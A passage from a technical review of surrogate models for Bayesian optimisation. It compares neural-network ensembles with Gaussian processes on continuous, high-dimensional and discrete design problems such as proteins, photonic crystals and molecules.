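Li and colleagues compared seven models on 15 problems, generally with ten trials per problem, each from a different set of initial measurements. All seven used expected improvement. One model was a standard Gaussian process, and another was an ensemble of five networks with three hidden layers of 128 units. Three more approximated the Bayesian posterior for networks of the same kind: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a less computationally demanding version that uses small batches of data, and a Laplace approximation applied to the whole network. The sixth, deep kernel learning, applied a Gaussian process to features that a network had learned. The last was an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process with a kernel derived from the network's architecture.

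Each ensemble member trained on its own random 80% of the measurements, a mild form of bootstrapping. By the weight-variance rule given earlier, this produces about half the spread of a full bootstrap. Random seeds add to the disagreement between members.

On six standard test functions, the ensemble consistently did worse than the other models. On two of them, one with only two inputs, its best value levelled off well below theirs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo roughly matched the Gaussian process and beat it on a ten-input function with many local peaks. The ensemble used the same architecture and prior choices as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so its weakness probably came from how five trained networks represent the posterior rather than from neural networks being unsuitable for these functions. Changing the number of members made little difference in many of the experiments. The ranking of the models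 also stayed mostly the same with networks of two 50-unit layers.

The six practical problems gave mixed results. The Gaussian process found the best settings for a lunar lander's controller and for a network of mobile-phone towers, while neural models did much better at scheduling pest control. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again generally beat the ensemble. The three problems that included discrete inputs showed no clear difference in pattern from the continuous ones, although a kernel based on distance might be expected to struggle with discrete inputs. If anything, the Gaussian process and the infinitely wide network did slightly better on these three than the approximations that need less computation.

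Neural models also require more design choices. Li and colleagues found that no single width, depth or prior worked best on every problem. They tried 200 configurations of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo model on each of three problems. This tuning helped greatly on the pest control problem but hardly at all on the phone tower problem. Each configuration required three complete searches, which makes this approach impractical when measurements are expensive.

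### Why few data produced less disagreement

With a fixed kernel, the variance of a Gaussian process can only fall as measurements arrive, but Li and colleagues found that the members of an ensemble sometimes disagreed less when the training set was smaller. This is close to the worst behaviour for a closed-loop search, because the search starts with very few measurements. One of the problems began with five, leaving four for each member, and most of the others began with ten.

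They attribute this to a small data set creating few distinct minima for the members to find. To test it, they took two trained members with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and computed the training loss along the straight line between them, at $w_2 + t(w_1 - w_2)$. With little data, the loss rose only slightly between the two members compared with its rise elsewhere. With more data, the members were in clearly separate basins. In an ensemble of ten, the members' weights were also more similar with less data. These tests used only one problem, which had five inputs and was one of the two on which the ensemble's best value had levelled off.

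The penalty on large weights may contribute to the ensemble's poor results, because it makes members more alike and has more influence relative to the data when measurements are few. A posterior, by contrast, stays close to the prior and spreads widely when there are few data. Prior functions were designed for this situation, but Li and colleagues' ensemble had none, so its results do not show how an ensemble with them would perform. Li and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper on Thompson sampling by Dai and colleagues, in which deep ensembles did badly because they explored the space poorly.

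If scarce data cause the problem, more data should help. Li and colleagues tried a function of 200 inputs, starting with 2,000 measurements and ending with 3,000, and the ensemble's relative performance improved greatly. This supports their explanation, although the function was a randomly generated neural network, which probably suits neural models. Few engineers could use the result, because standard benchmarks for this kind of search rarely exceed about 600 measurements and real experiments often allow far fewer.

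A poor search can come from poor predictions or poor uncertainty estimates. To separate the two, Li and colleagues built hybrids that take the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another. In problems with few inputs, the Gaussian process needed both its own mean and uncertainty to do well. In higher dimensions, the best combination was the mean from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the uncertainty from the Gaussian process. Replacing the Gaussian process's mean with that of the infinitely wide network also improved the search on a range of problems. So the networks often predicted better, but the Gaussian process usually gave a better estimate of where those predictions might be wrong. None of the hybrids used the ensemble, so it remains unclear how much of the ensemble's failure came from its uncertainty estimate, which is the disagreement among its members. An engineer could try pairing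 an ensemble's mean with a Gaussian process's $\sigma(x)$.

### Where ensembles won

In the nanoparticle problem, Kim and colleagues' plain ensemble of ten networks also trailed the Gaussian process. Its improvement over random search was 39% as large as the Gaussian process's after 250 measurements and 79% as large after 1,000. The shrinking gap fits the idea that ensembles need more data, but on a second objective, which rewarded scattering at all the longer wavelengths, the figure stayed close to 85% throughout.

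Ensembles did much better in a problem with more structure. A photonic crystal is a repeating pattern of two materials that controls which frequencies of light can pass through it. Kim and colleagues described each pattern with 51 numbers, which a formula turns into an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A simulation gives the crystal's density of states, a spectrum of 500 values $z_i$ that measures how many modes of light it allows at each frequency. The aim is to empty a band of frequencies, so the objective is

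$$h(z) = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{outside band}} z_i}{1 + \sum_{i\ \text{in band}} z_i}.$$

The table gives the average best score after 250 and 1,000 measurements for two families of patterns. "Spectrum" means the networks learned to predict all 500 values, and "convolutional" means the networks took the image as input instead of the 51 numbers.

| Model | Family A, 250 | Family A, 1,000 | Family B, 250 | Family B, 1,000 |
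|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 141 | 402 | 471 | 485 |
| Gaussian process | 548 | 2,109 | 781 | 3,502 |
| Ensemble | 30 | 841 | 216 | 1,318 |
| Ensemble, spectrum | 305 | 1,310 | 2,909 | 3,633 |
| Convolutional ensemble | 1,140 | 2,375 | 390 | 2,070 |
| Convolutional ensemble, spectrum | 2,623 | 3,468 | 3,752 | 4,002 |
| TuRBO, five regions | 3,738 | 4,456 | 4,128 | 4,466 |

Many of the middling scores have standard errors of several hundred, so small differences between them mean little. The plain ensemble scored below the Gaussian process in all four columns, although only the gaps after 1,000 measurements are clear. The ensemble with both kinds of added knowledge scored above the Gaussian process in all four.

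Predicting the spectrum helps because $h$ is hard to learn directly. Suppose the values outside the band add up to 4,000. If the values inside add up to 9, the score is 400, and if they add up to 0.1, it is about 3,600. A modest change in the spectrum therefore changes the score ninefold. Instead of learning this jump, the engineer has each member predict a spectrum $g_m(x)$, computes $h(g_m(x))$ for each, and uses those scores in the expected-improvement average. A Gaussian process that predicts many outputs is also possible, but on this problem it took 500 times as long as an ordinary one. Kim and colleagues could run it for only a few rounds, in which it did no better than random search.

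The convolutional networks helped because shifting a repeating pattern sideways does not change the crystal. A network with this symmetry built in learns about every shifted copy from one measurement. Kim and colleagues also trained a network without the symmetry on shifted, flipped and rotated copies of each image. This did as well as building the symmetry in for family A, which contains all the shifted copies, but it slowed the early search in family B, which does not contain them.

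The last row of the table weakens the case for ensembles. TuRBO fits separate Gaussian processes inside small boxes, called trust regions, which it moves and resizes as the search proceeds. Although it used only the 51 numbers, without images or spectra, it outperformed every ensemble. The structured ensembles therefore did better than a Gaussian process that modelled the whole space at once, but worse than Gaussian processes fitted locally.

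Kim and colleagues regard ensembles as consistently among the best of the neural models they tried, whereas Li and colleagues regard them as among the worst. The main reason is probably that Kim and colleagues compared ensembles mostly with variational approximations, which were weak or hard to tune, and did not test the full version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Calibration does not explain which method found better crystals. On 1,000 random patterns from family A, the ensembles were reasonably well calibrated and the Gaussian process was considerably underconfident, yet the plain ensemble found much worse crystals than the Gaussian process did. *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* similarly found that, within a family of models, better-calibrated runs generally did no better.

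Besides using different surrogates, these runs differed in how Kim and colleagues chose each new input. For the ensembles, they chose it from 100,000 random candidates, and larger pools tended to give better results. For the Gaussian process, they used a gradient-based optimiser.

Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026), in *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, show that the way candidates are proposed can affect the results. They searched a 256-dimensional space of codes for molecules, with 30 evaluations per run. Codes for real molecules lie close to a spherical shell, while many search methods propose candidates from a surrounding box. When they picked the best of 2,048 random candidates, a Gaussian process did better with candidates from the shell on 9 of 11 tasks. The shell had no such advantage when they used a gradient-based optimiser. The Gaussian process was also ahead of a simple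 search on the shell without a surrogate early on, but after 30 evaluations they could detect no difference. If a comparison of surrogates does not hold the candidate search fixed, it may attribute to the surrogate a difference that the search caused.

### Distance in high dimensions

Neural models looked strongest in Li and colleagues' high-dimensional problems. These were random polynomials, functions drawn from random neural networks, and the task of setting all the weights of a small image classifier, which had more than 6,000 inputs. The infinitely wide network did best, and the other neural models also beat the Gaussian process. But the Gaussian process had a handicap that later work has largely removed.

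The handicap concerns distance. If two inputs have $D$ coordinates drawn at random between 0 and 1, the squared distance between them averages $D/6$, so inputs move further apart as dimensions are added. A kernel that depends on distance compares it with the length-scale $\ell$. Li and colleagues used the Matérn-5/2 kernel, under which the correlation at distance $d$ is

$$\left(1 + \sqrt5\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r}, \qquad r = d/\ell.$$

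Their prior for $\ell$ was a gamma distribution that peaks at 1/3, whatever the number of inputs. The alternative, which Hvarfner and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a prior that grows with dimension:

$$\log \ell \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\sqrt2 + \tfrac12 \log D,\; 3\right).$$

It peaks at about $0.2\sqrt D$, so the length-scale grows at the same rate as the typical distance. The table compares the correlation between two typical random inputs when $\ell$ is at the peak of each prior.

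| Inputs | Correlation, fixed prior | Length-scale, scaled prior | Correlation, scaled prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 50 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 200 | $8 \times 10^{-15}$ | 2.9 | 0.14 |

With 200 inputs and the fixed prior, the measurements give almost no information about any other typical input. The mean and variance there are essentially those of the prior, so expected improvement is nearly the same everywhere and the search is close to random.

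The data can in principle increase the length-scales, but if each input has its own, a few hundred measurements are unlikely to outweigh the prior. Moving one length-scale from 1/3 to 2.9 lowers the logarithm of the gamma prior by 11, and moving all 200 lowers it by about 2,200. Also, when all the correlations are practically zero, a small change in a length-scale leaves the fit unchanged, so the fit provides no gradient for a gradient-based optimiser to use.

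*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) describes how researchers dealt with these problems. Hvarfner and colleagues found that the scaled prior made ordinary Gaussian processes perform much better in high dimensions than earlier tests had suggested. Xu and colleagues (2025) emphasised starting the fit from length-scales suited to the dimension, which addresses the numerical obstacle. Papenmeier and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the search for the next input, particularly to starting it from good measured inputs with a random subset of their coordinates changed. None of these changes requires a neural network, a trust region or an assumption that only a few inputs matter.

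### Simpler Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process usually has a separate length-scale for each input, so some inputs can matter more than others. Tang and colleagues asked whether a search has enough data to estimate all the length-scales. The kernel depends on the weighted squared distance $\sum_k \eta_k (x_k - x'_k)^2$, where $\eta_k = 1/\ell_k^2$. Apart from the prior, the measurements influence the fit only through these distances between pairs of measured inputs.

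For example, suppose we have two inputs and two measurements, at opposite corners of the unit square. The weighted squared distance between the measurements is $\eta_1 + \eta_2$. The weights $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$ both give 4, so they fit the data equally well. Now consider a new design that differs from the first measured one only in its first input, by 1. With a squared-exponential kernel, $e^{-\text{distance}^2/2}$, its correlation with that measurement is 0.61 under the first set of weights and 0.22 under the second, so the two sets give very different predictions for the new design.

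There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ measurements. Ten measurements give 45 pairs, so if there are more than 45 inputs, some changes to the length-scales are certain to have no effect on the fit. A prior can still determine the length-scales, but it adds no information about the objective. With enough measurements, such changes are no longer guaranteed to exist, though many changes may still affect the fit only slightly.

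Tang and colleagues replaced the separate length-scales with a single shared one and kept the rest of the method, including the scaled prior. They ran ten matched pairs of searches on each of 12 problems with between 100 and 6,392 inputs. The shared length-scale gave significantly better final results on eight problems, without correcting for multiple tests. On another problem, tuning a classifier with 388 settings, it did worse in eight of the ten pairs. Two of the eight wins were on test functions that treat every input alike, which favours a shared length-scale. Two others were more surprising, because they were on random functions that had a different length-scale for each input. On such functions, separate length-scales did better only when Tang and colleagues widened the range of length-scales to span a factor of 199.

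Some recent models are simpler still. Doumont, Moss and Hennig (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Optimization Through Linear Models*, build on earlier work by an overlapping team, which used Bayesian linear regression as the surrogate. A linear function over a box always has its maximum at a corner, which would make for a poor search. The method therefore first projects each rescaled input $z$ onto a sphere,

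$$P(z) = \frac{\big(2z,\ \lVert z\rVert^2 - 1\big)}{\lVert z\rVert^2 + 1},$$

and fits a linear function of $P(z)$, which can peak inside the box. Doumont and colleagues also use a single length-scale, leaving four parameters to fit. On six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs and 1,000 measurements each, this model performed about as well on average as a standard Gaussian process with the modern settings. With 12 to 33 inputs, it needed a trust region and only the most recent measurements to stay competitive, presumably because there were then enough data to learn a more complicated function.

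### How much of the neural advantage remains

Li and colleagues' most successful neural model in high dimensions was an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and cannot learn features from the data. They concluded that a good prior mattered more in these problems than the ability to learn a representation. Since that ability is the main attraction of ensembles, their result is weak support for ensembles even at face value.

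Part of the infinitely wide network's advantage probably came from avoiding the distance problem. Its kernel depends on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. For random inputs between 0 and 1, the cosine of that angle is close to 0.75 in high dimensions. In a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, this gives a correlation of about 0.79 between the outputs at the two inputs, and further layers raise it. The correlation therefore does not vanish as the number of dimensions grows. The scaled prior has the same effect for a standard kernel.

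The two models' fit to random data shows the same pattern. On one family of test functions with 20 inputs, the standard Gaussian process gave 1,000 random measurements a higher log-likelihood than the infinitely wide network did (−1,657 against −2,070). With 100 inputs, its log-likelihood was much lower than the network's (−4,132 against −2,457). A length-scale prior that fits worse as the dimension grows would produce such a reversal, though other differences between the kernels may also contribute.

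When simple models do well, networks also have less room to improve on them. If a linear model with four parameters can match a modern Gaussian process on problems with thousands of inputs, 1,000 measurements may be too few for a learned measure of similarity to help much on those problems. But two of Li and colleagues' three kinds of high-dimensional objective involved neural networks, and a kernel derived from a network may still have an advantage on such functions, even over a corrected Gaussian process.

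The best test would compare a neural ensemble with a corrected Gaussian process on the same problems, using the same candidate search. Tang and colleagues compared their method with trust regions, low-dimensional subspaces, sparse priors, linear models and an evolutionary algorithm, but not with any neural surrogate, so the judgement has to combine separate studies. In those studies, most of the apparent advantage of neural networks on generic high-dimensional inputs seems to come from comparing them with a weak Gaussian process, and there is little sign that ensembles in particular had an advantage in the first place.

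Two advantages do not depend on that weakness. One is the use of known structure, as in the photonic crystals, where the spectrum and the symmetry greatly improved the ensemble. The other is the ability to model functions that vary much faster in some regions than in others, which a standard kernel cannot represent with any single length-scale. In an example from Li and colleagues with one input and 20 measurements, the Gaussian process missed a narrow region of rapid variation and settled on a lower peak, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide network found the true maximum. A scaled prior would not fix this, but a trust region might, because it lets the length-scale vary between regions.

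### Running times

Computation favours the Gaussian process in small searches. The table gives Li and colleagues' average time in seconds for one complete trial.

| Problem | Inputs | Gaussian process | Infinitely wide network | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin test function | 2 | 3 | 4 | 214 | 190 |
| Interferometer alignment | 4 | 16 | 18 | 690 | 945 |
| Lunar lander | 12 | 459 | 621 | 3,119 | 829 |
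| Setting a classifier's weights | over 6,000 | 4,719 | 4,937 | 4,283 | 3,008 |

The ensemble took longer than the Gaussian process on 14 of the 15 problems, by a factor of about 70 on the smallest. The exception was the classifier, where the Gaussian process had thousands of coordinates to handle. Training the members in parallel would shorten the ensemble's times. None of these differences matters if each measurement takes a day in a laboratory.

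Computing times matter when the true objective is a fast simulation. For 1,000 measurements of a 100-input function on one graphics processor, Tang and colleagues' search took 30 minutes with a shared length-scale and 54 minutes with separate ones. TuRBO took 59 minutes. A method that places a sparse prior on the inputs took 21 hours for half as many measurements. Doumont and colleagues report that their linear model was about 700 times faster than the standard Gaussian process on high-dimensional problems. The standard method spent most of its time fitting length-scales and searching for the next input. The linear model saves time by making both steps nearly exact calculations. An ensemble has no comparable shortcut, because its members are nonlinear and need training.

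Ensembles of simpler models can need much less computation. A random forest, for example, is usually a bootstrapped ensemble of decision trees. Krokidas, Rekatsinas and colleagues (2026), in *Frugal Bayesian Optimization*, compared forests and two other scalable models with a Gaussian process on eight test functions of four inputs, with 20 runs of up to 1,000 measurements each. The forest's training time grew linearly with the amount of data and its memory use stayed small, while the Gaussian process's training time grew faster than linearly and its memory use kept rising.

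The forest made the most progress per second on all eight functions. NGBoost, which combines many small trees and predicts a distribution, made the most progress per measurement on six of them, and the Gaussian process came last or second to last on most by that measure. The scoring rewarded finding many of the 100 best candidates as well as the single best one, and all eight functions have many local peaks, which may suit trees better than a smooth kernel. Li and colleagues' Gaussian process did well on other standard functions, so the ranking evidently depends on the problem. But these results suggest that an engineer who wants an ensemble for a small number of continuous inputs should try trees before neural networks.

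## Discrete inputs: categories, sequences and molecules

A protein engineer can swap one amino acid for another, but nothing lies halfway between the two. Because a small step away from one valid sequence does not lead to another, closed-loop search cannot use an ordinary gradient of the acquisition rule to choose the next input to measure. A Gaussian process also needs a kernel that gives a meaningful similarity between sequences, molecules or other discrete designs. An ensemble of neural networks needs no kernel, but choosing the next input is still a search problem. In direct tests on proteins, ensembles have often done better than Gaussian processes. This seems to be mostly because they predicted better on average, with little sign that disagreement among the networks guided the search well.

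### Rounding

The simplest way to handle discrete options is to number them, treat the numbers as continuous in the model, and round. For example, if a component comes only in whole sizes from 0 to 5 and the acquisition rule peaks at 2.3, that value has to be rounded. *Continuous Surrogate-Based Optimization Algorithms Are Well-Suited for Expensive Discrete Problems* (Karlsson, Bliek and colleagues, 2021) describes three places to do the rounding.

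- The engineer can round the proposal to 2, then measure and record it there. If the peak stays near 2.3, the search keeps measuring size 2.
- The engineer can measure size 2 but record the result at 2.3. This works with existing software, but the model treats 1.8 and 2.3 as different inputs although both mean size 2.
- The engineer can round inside the kernel, using $k(\mathrm{round}(x), \mathrm{round}(x'))$. All values between 1.5 and 2.5 then have the same mean and variance. According to Karlsson and colleagues, this gives the best results, but it turns the acquisition rule into a staircase whose gradient is zero on every step.

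They tested the version that records 2.3 on four problems, with at most 500 evaluations each. One problem was to choose among eight options for each of 49 slots in an industrial gas filter. Continuous models, including a Gaussian process, were competitive with models designed for discrete inputs.

### Counting matching positions

Rounding makes less sense for amino acids, which have no natural order. Numbering them from 1 to 20 would make number 10 look much more like number 11 than like number 20. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each position 20 entries, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The overlap kernel, also called the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two sequences match:

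$$k(x,x') = \frac{b}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}[x_i = x'_i],$$

where $D$ is the number of positions and $b$ is the prior variance. Two of the thirteen-position fluorescent proteins that differ at three positions have a correlation of 10/13, or 0.77. If the prior variance is 1 and one of them has a measured brightness of 2, the Gaussian process predicts 1.54 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.64.

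Doumont and colleagues describe this kernel as the combinatorial counterpart of the linear kernel. A Gaussian process that uses it is a linear model with one weight for each amino acid at each position, so it cannot represent interactions between mutations (epistasis). For example, two mutations might each lower brightness by 1 but together raise it by 1. A linear model that had learned the two single effects would predict that the pair lowers brightness by 2.

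A squared-exponential kernel on one-hot inputs can represent such interactions. If two sequences differ at $h$ positions, their correlation is $e^{-h/\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ is the length-scale. But with a shared length-scale, this kernel treats all substitutions as equally large, as the overlap kernel does, even though some amino acids are chemically much more alike than others.

### Strings, graphs and fingerprints

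Comparing sequences position by position fails when one is a shifted copy of the other. ACDEF and GACDE match at no position, so their similarity is zero. A string kernel counts shared pieces. Each sequence here contains four adjacent pairs, and they share three (AC, CD and DE), so a kernel that counts pairs gives a similarity of 0.75. More elaborate string kernels also count pieces with gaps, at a lower weight, but take longer to compute as sequences grow.

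Graph kernels do something similar for molecules. The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel counts matching atoms, then relabels each atom with its neighbours and counts again. Ethanol and dimethyl ether have the same atoms, and without the hydrogens their structures are C–C–O and C–O–C. Each has two carbons and one oxygen, so multiplying the matching counts and adding them gives $2\times2 + 1\times1 = 5$ in the first round. The second round adds nothing because none of the new labels match. For example, ethanol's oxygen has one carbon neighbour and the ether's has two. The total of 5 becomes 0.56 after scaling so that each molecule has similarity 1 with itself.

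A graph can also represent the search space, with an edge between any two designs that differ by one change. A diffusion kernel makes two designs less similar the more edges separate them. For on–off variables, designs that differ in $h$ variables have correlation $(\tanh\beta)^h$, where $\beta$ is the kernel's parameter. With $\beta = 1$, the correlation is 0.76 after one change and 0.44 after three. Xiang, Xu and Lu (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization*, list diffusion and string kernels among the main tools for categorical inputs.

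Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a long list of zeros and ones that records which small fragments it contains. The usual kernel for fingerprints is the Tanimoto kernel, which *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026) gives as

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2\,\frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert x'\rVert^2 - \langle x,x'\rangle}.$$

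The Tanimoto similarity is the number of fragments that both molecules contain divided by the number that at least one contains. Suppose two molecules have ten fragments each and share none, while two larger ones have 50 each and share 40. Each pair differs in 20 entries, so the Euclidean distance is the same for both, but the Tanimoto similarity is 0 for the first pair and 40/60, or 0.67, for the second. If the fingerprint records how often each fragment occurs, the engineer can compare the two molecules' counts for each fragment, then divide the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. *Hash Collisions in Molecular Fingerprints* (2025) uses this form.

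### Learned embeddings

The engineer can take a similarity measure from a network trained on many unlabelled examples instead of choosing one by hand. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in natural sequences, and in doing so learns to represent each protein as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Applying any ordinary kernel $k$ to the embeddings $\psi(x)$ gives a kernel on proteins, $k(\psi(x), \psi(x'))$.

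The embedding may still hide the differences that matter. Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, used a language model that gives 1,280 numbers for each amino acid, and averaged them over the sequence. In a protein of 300 amino acids, a mutation that changed only the numbers at its own position would move the average by 1/300 of that change, though in practice the numbers at other positions change too. A general embedding also reflects what is common in nature, which may have little to do with the property the engineer wants.

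Fine-tuning adapts the embedding to the measurements. Xiang and colleagues train a small correction to a language model's weights together with a Bayesian last layer, which estimates the uncertainty. The best size for the correction is hard to know in advance, so they combine several models with corrections of different sizes and give more weight to those that predict new measurements well. They report better results than existing methods on high-dimensional benchmarks and molecular design tasks.

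### Finding the next input to measure

When only a few positions in a protein vary, the engineer can score every sequence. Four positions give 160,000 sequences and five give 3.2 million, which a computer can handle easily. Varying every position in a 300-residue protein gives $20^{300}$ sequences, so the search can score only a tiny fraction of them.

Local search works like the one-mutation-at-a-time search in the opening section, but starts from good measured sequences and follows the acquisition score. A protein of 300 amino acids has a manageable 5,700 single mutants, but about 16 million double mutants. Xiang and colleagues use a trust region for categories, which keeps the search within a set number of changes of the best design so far.

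Evolutionary search keeps a population of sequences, mutates them and discards those with the lowest scores. In *Deep learning-guided evolutionary optimization for protein design* (2026), a genetic algorithm proposes sequences and a surrogate, which can use language-model embeddings, helps choose which to evaluate. The surrogate adds little overhead as long as scoring a sequence with it takes far fewer resources than evaluating the sequence.

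A search can use gradients if it moves through a continuous code. Stanton, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Bayesian Optimization for Biological Sequence Design with Denoising Autoencoders*, train an autoencoder, a network that converts sequences to codes and back, together with a Gaussian process on the codes, so the acquisition rule has a gradient with respect to the code. The search has to stay among codes that correspond to sensible sequences, a problem Průšek and colleagues also had with molecules.

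With the overlap kernel, Thompson sampling needs none of these methods. A function drawn from the posterior is a table of weights, so its maximum is the sequence with the highest-weighted amino acid at each position. For 300 positions, that means comparing 6,000 weights. This works only because the model has no interactions between positions.

### What an ensemble avoids

A neural network can take a one-hot sequence and learn from the measurements which differences between sequences matter, so the engineer needs no similarity formula or kernel matrix. *Protein Sequence Design with Batch Bayesian Optimisation* (2023), for example, replaces a Gaussian process's mean and variance with the mean and variance of predictions from several convolutional networks.

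The engineer still makes assumptions about similarity when choosing an encoding and an architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it can recognise the motif ACDE wherever it occurs, much as a string kernel can. A fully connected network has to learn the motif separately at each position.

Ensembles also do not solve the problem of searching over discrete inputs. A network has a gradient with respect to its one-hot inputs, but following it leads to inputs such as 60% alanine and 40% glycine, which never appear in the training data. Engineers therefore tend to combine ensembles with the same mutation-based searches they use with Gaussian processes.

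### Simulated protein design

*Effective Surrogate Models for Protein Design with Bayesian Optimization* (Gruver, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared five surrogates over 20 rounds of 100 queries. Three were ensembles, of which one used convolutional networks and one used recurrent networks, both reading the sequence directly, while the third used embeddings from a protein language model. The other two were Gaussian processes, one with a string kernel and one with a standard kernel on the embeddings. All five used the upper confidence bound with the same genetic search, so the search cannot explain differences in their results.

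The tests combined three protein data sets with three computable objectives: the number of times a certain pair of amino acids occurs, the folding energy of the corresponding RNA, and the output of a network trained on the real measurements. The two ensembles that took the sequence itself as input consistently found better sequences, and found them sooner.

To find out why, Gruver and colleagues trained each surrogate on sequences from the first ten rounds of a genetic search and tested it on the next ten rounds, where scores were higher. The Gaussian processes and the embedding models were well calibrated on familiar sequences, but their predictions and calibration were much worse on the later ones. The ensembles of convolutional and recurrent networks still performed well on the later sequences.

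The ensemble on embeddings was among the models that failed this test, so using an ensemble was not enough, and the representation mattered at least as much. In an illustration using the RNA objective, the Gaussian process on embeddings had the better uncertainty estimates, because its variance rose everywhere far from the data, but its errors also grew faster. This suggests that the successful ensembles benefited mainly from better predictions. One of the three objectives was itself a convolutional network, which probably favoured the convolutional ensemble.

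*Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (Yang, Lal and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations on two proteins for which earlier laboratory studies had measured nearly all 160,000 amino-acid combinations at four positions. Each run began with 96 random variants and added four batches of 96, for 480 measurements in total, or 0.3% of the possibilities. The simulations crossed four encodings with four models and three acquisition rules, and repeated each setup from 70 random starts.

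The models were a Gaussian process, a deep kernel model (a Gaussian process on learned features), an ensemble of five neural networks, and an ensemble of five boosted models, each of which adds up many simple predictors. Each ensemble member trained on a random 90% of the data, a mild form of bootstrapping. The ensembles performed most consistently across encodings. The Gaussian process worked better with a few chemical descriptors per amino acid than with high-dimensional encodings, and it could not use language-model embeddings, which had 1,280 numbers per position and 5,120 in total. Yang and colleagues report that suitable length-scale priors, which had made Gaussian processes work well on continuous inputs, did not have the same effect here.

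Most versions also beat the average result of directed evolution, in which the engineer tries every amino acid at one position, keeps the best and moves to the next. But one pass through four positions requires measuring only 76 new variants, while the model-based searches used 480 measurements, so part of their advantage may come from the extra measurements.

### Two laboratory tests

Yang and colleagues then used their ensemble to improve an enzyme. The enzyme's product has two forms, *cis* and *trans*, which differ in how their atoms are arranged in space. The starting enzyme turned about 40% of its raw material into product, and made three times as much of the *trans* form as the *cis* form. Yang and colleagues wanted a high yield of the *cis* form, and varied five positions in the enzyme's active site. Combining the best single mutations did not work, as one would expect if the mutations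 interact strongly.

The researchers first measured 216 random variants. They then trained five networks on one-hot inputs and used Thompson sampling to choose 90 more. Nearly a third of these beat the best random variant, and the best gave a 93% yield with a *cis*-to-*trans* ratio of 12 to 1. Another 90 variants raised the best yield to 99% and the ratio to 14 to 1. In all, the researchers measured about 0.01% of the 3.2 million possible sequences.

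The whole procedure did impressively, but the result does not show how much the ensemble's disagreement contributed, because the laboratory test had no parallel batch chosen by a Gaussian process or by the ensemble's mean alone. Thompson sampling with five members also has only five functions to maximise, so most of the 90 sequences must have been the members' lower-ranked choices.

Gruver and colleagues ran a laboratory test that aimed to widen the gap between the wavelengths at which a fluorescent protein absorbs and emits light. They used the ensemble to choose 30 variants, each with at most three changes from a known protein, and random scores to choose ten as a control.

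| Selection | Average gap before | Average gap after | Change in maximum brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 37 nm | 73 nm | −57% |
| Ensemble | 31 nm | 89 nm | −86% |

Both the ensemble's variants and the random ones improved greatly. The ensemble's improved more but also lost more brightness. Each method had only one small batch, so the difference is only suggestive. The engineers had not included brightness in the objective, and note that they should have set a minimum. The acquisition rule also gave disagreement a weight of only 0.1, so the selection was close to greedy, depending almost entirely on the predicted value.

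### Neural architectures

Neural architecture search looks for the network design that will be most accurate after training. *BANANAS* (White, Neiswanger and Savani, 2021) uses an ensemble of five small networks to predict the accuracy of larger ones. Its main tests used a table of known accuracies for about 423,000 architectures, each a graph of up to seven nodes.

A list of the edges in such a graph depends on the arbitrary numbering of its nodes. White and colleagues instead use an entry for each possible path from input to output, set to 1 if the architecture contains that path. With three operations and up to five steps, there are $1+3+9+27+81+243 = 364$ paths. Keeping only the 20 most likely paths did not worsen the search, perhaps because the networks had been overfitting to rare ones.

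White and colleagues changed one component at a time, using 150 evaluations per search and 200 trials. The encoding and the method of proposing candidates mattered more than the acquisition rule. Small mutations of the best architectures found so far made better candidates than a random pool. They suggest that the ensemble predicts more accurately for architectures close to those it was trained on.

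The complete method came first among 14, ahead of two that used Gaussian processes. This is weak evidence about the surrogates, because the methods also differed in their encodings and candidate searches. Local search, which uses no model, came second. But on a much larger space of about $10^{18}$ architectures, local search reached an error of 3.49%, compared with 2.64% for the ensemble method in the same computing time. A search that trained a single large network by gradient descent reached 2.68% in less than half the time.

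### Molecules

For molecules, the evidence favours Gaussian processes, at least when data are scarce. *GAUCHE* (2022), which introduces a software library for Gaussian processes in chemistry, compares them with several neural models on four datasets of measured molecular properties, including solubility. One neural model was a deep ensemble of convolutional networks that took each molecule as input, written as a string of symbols. The neural models generally did no better than Gaussian processes with string kernels or with simple kernels on hand-designed features.

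For small and medium data sets, the library's developers recommend the Tanimoto kernel on fingerprints extended with counts of known chemical fragments, which they found accurate, well calibrated and fast. A fingerprint already contains much of what chemists know about similarity, whereas the networks had to learn this from the measurements. However, the developers tested prediction, and a model that predicts well on ordinary molecules can still fail on those that a search selects.

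Chemists also use random forests, the bootstrapped tree ensembles that did well on continuous inputs. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* describes them as a standard surrogate for fingerprints and uses a forest of 256 trees. A random forest takes the same fingerprint as the Gaussian process, so comparing the two would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the representation. In *GAUCHE*, the ensemble differed from the recommended Gaussian process in both model and representation.

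### How strong are current Gaussian process methods?

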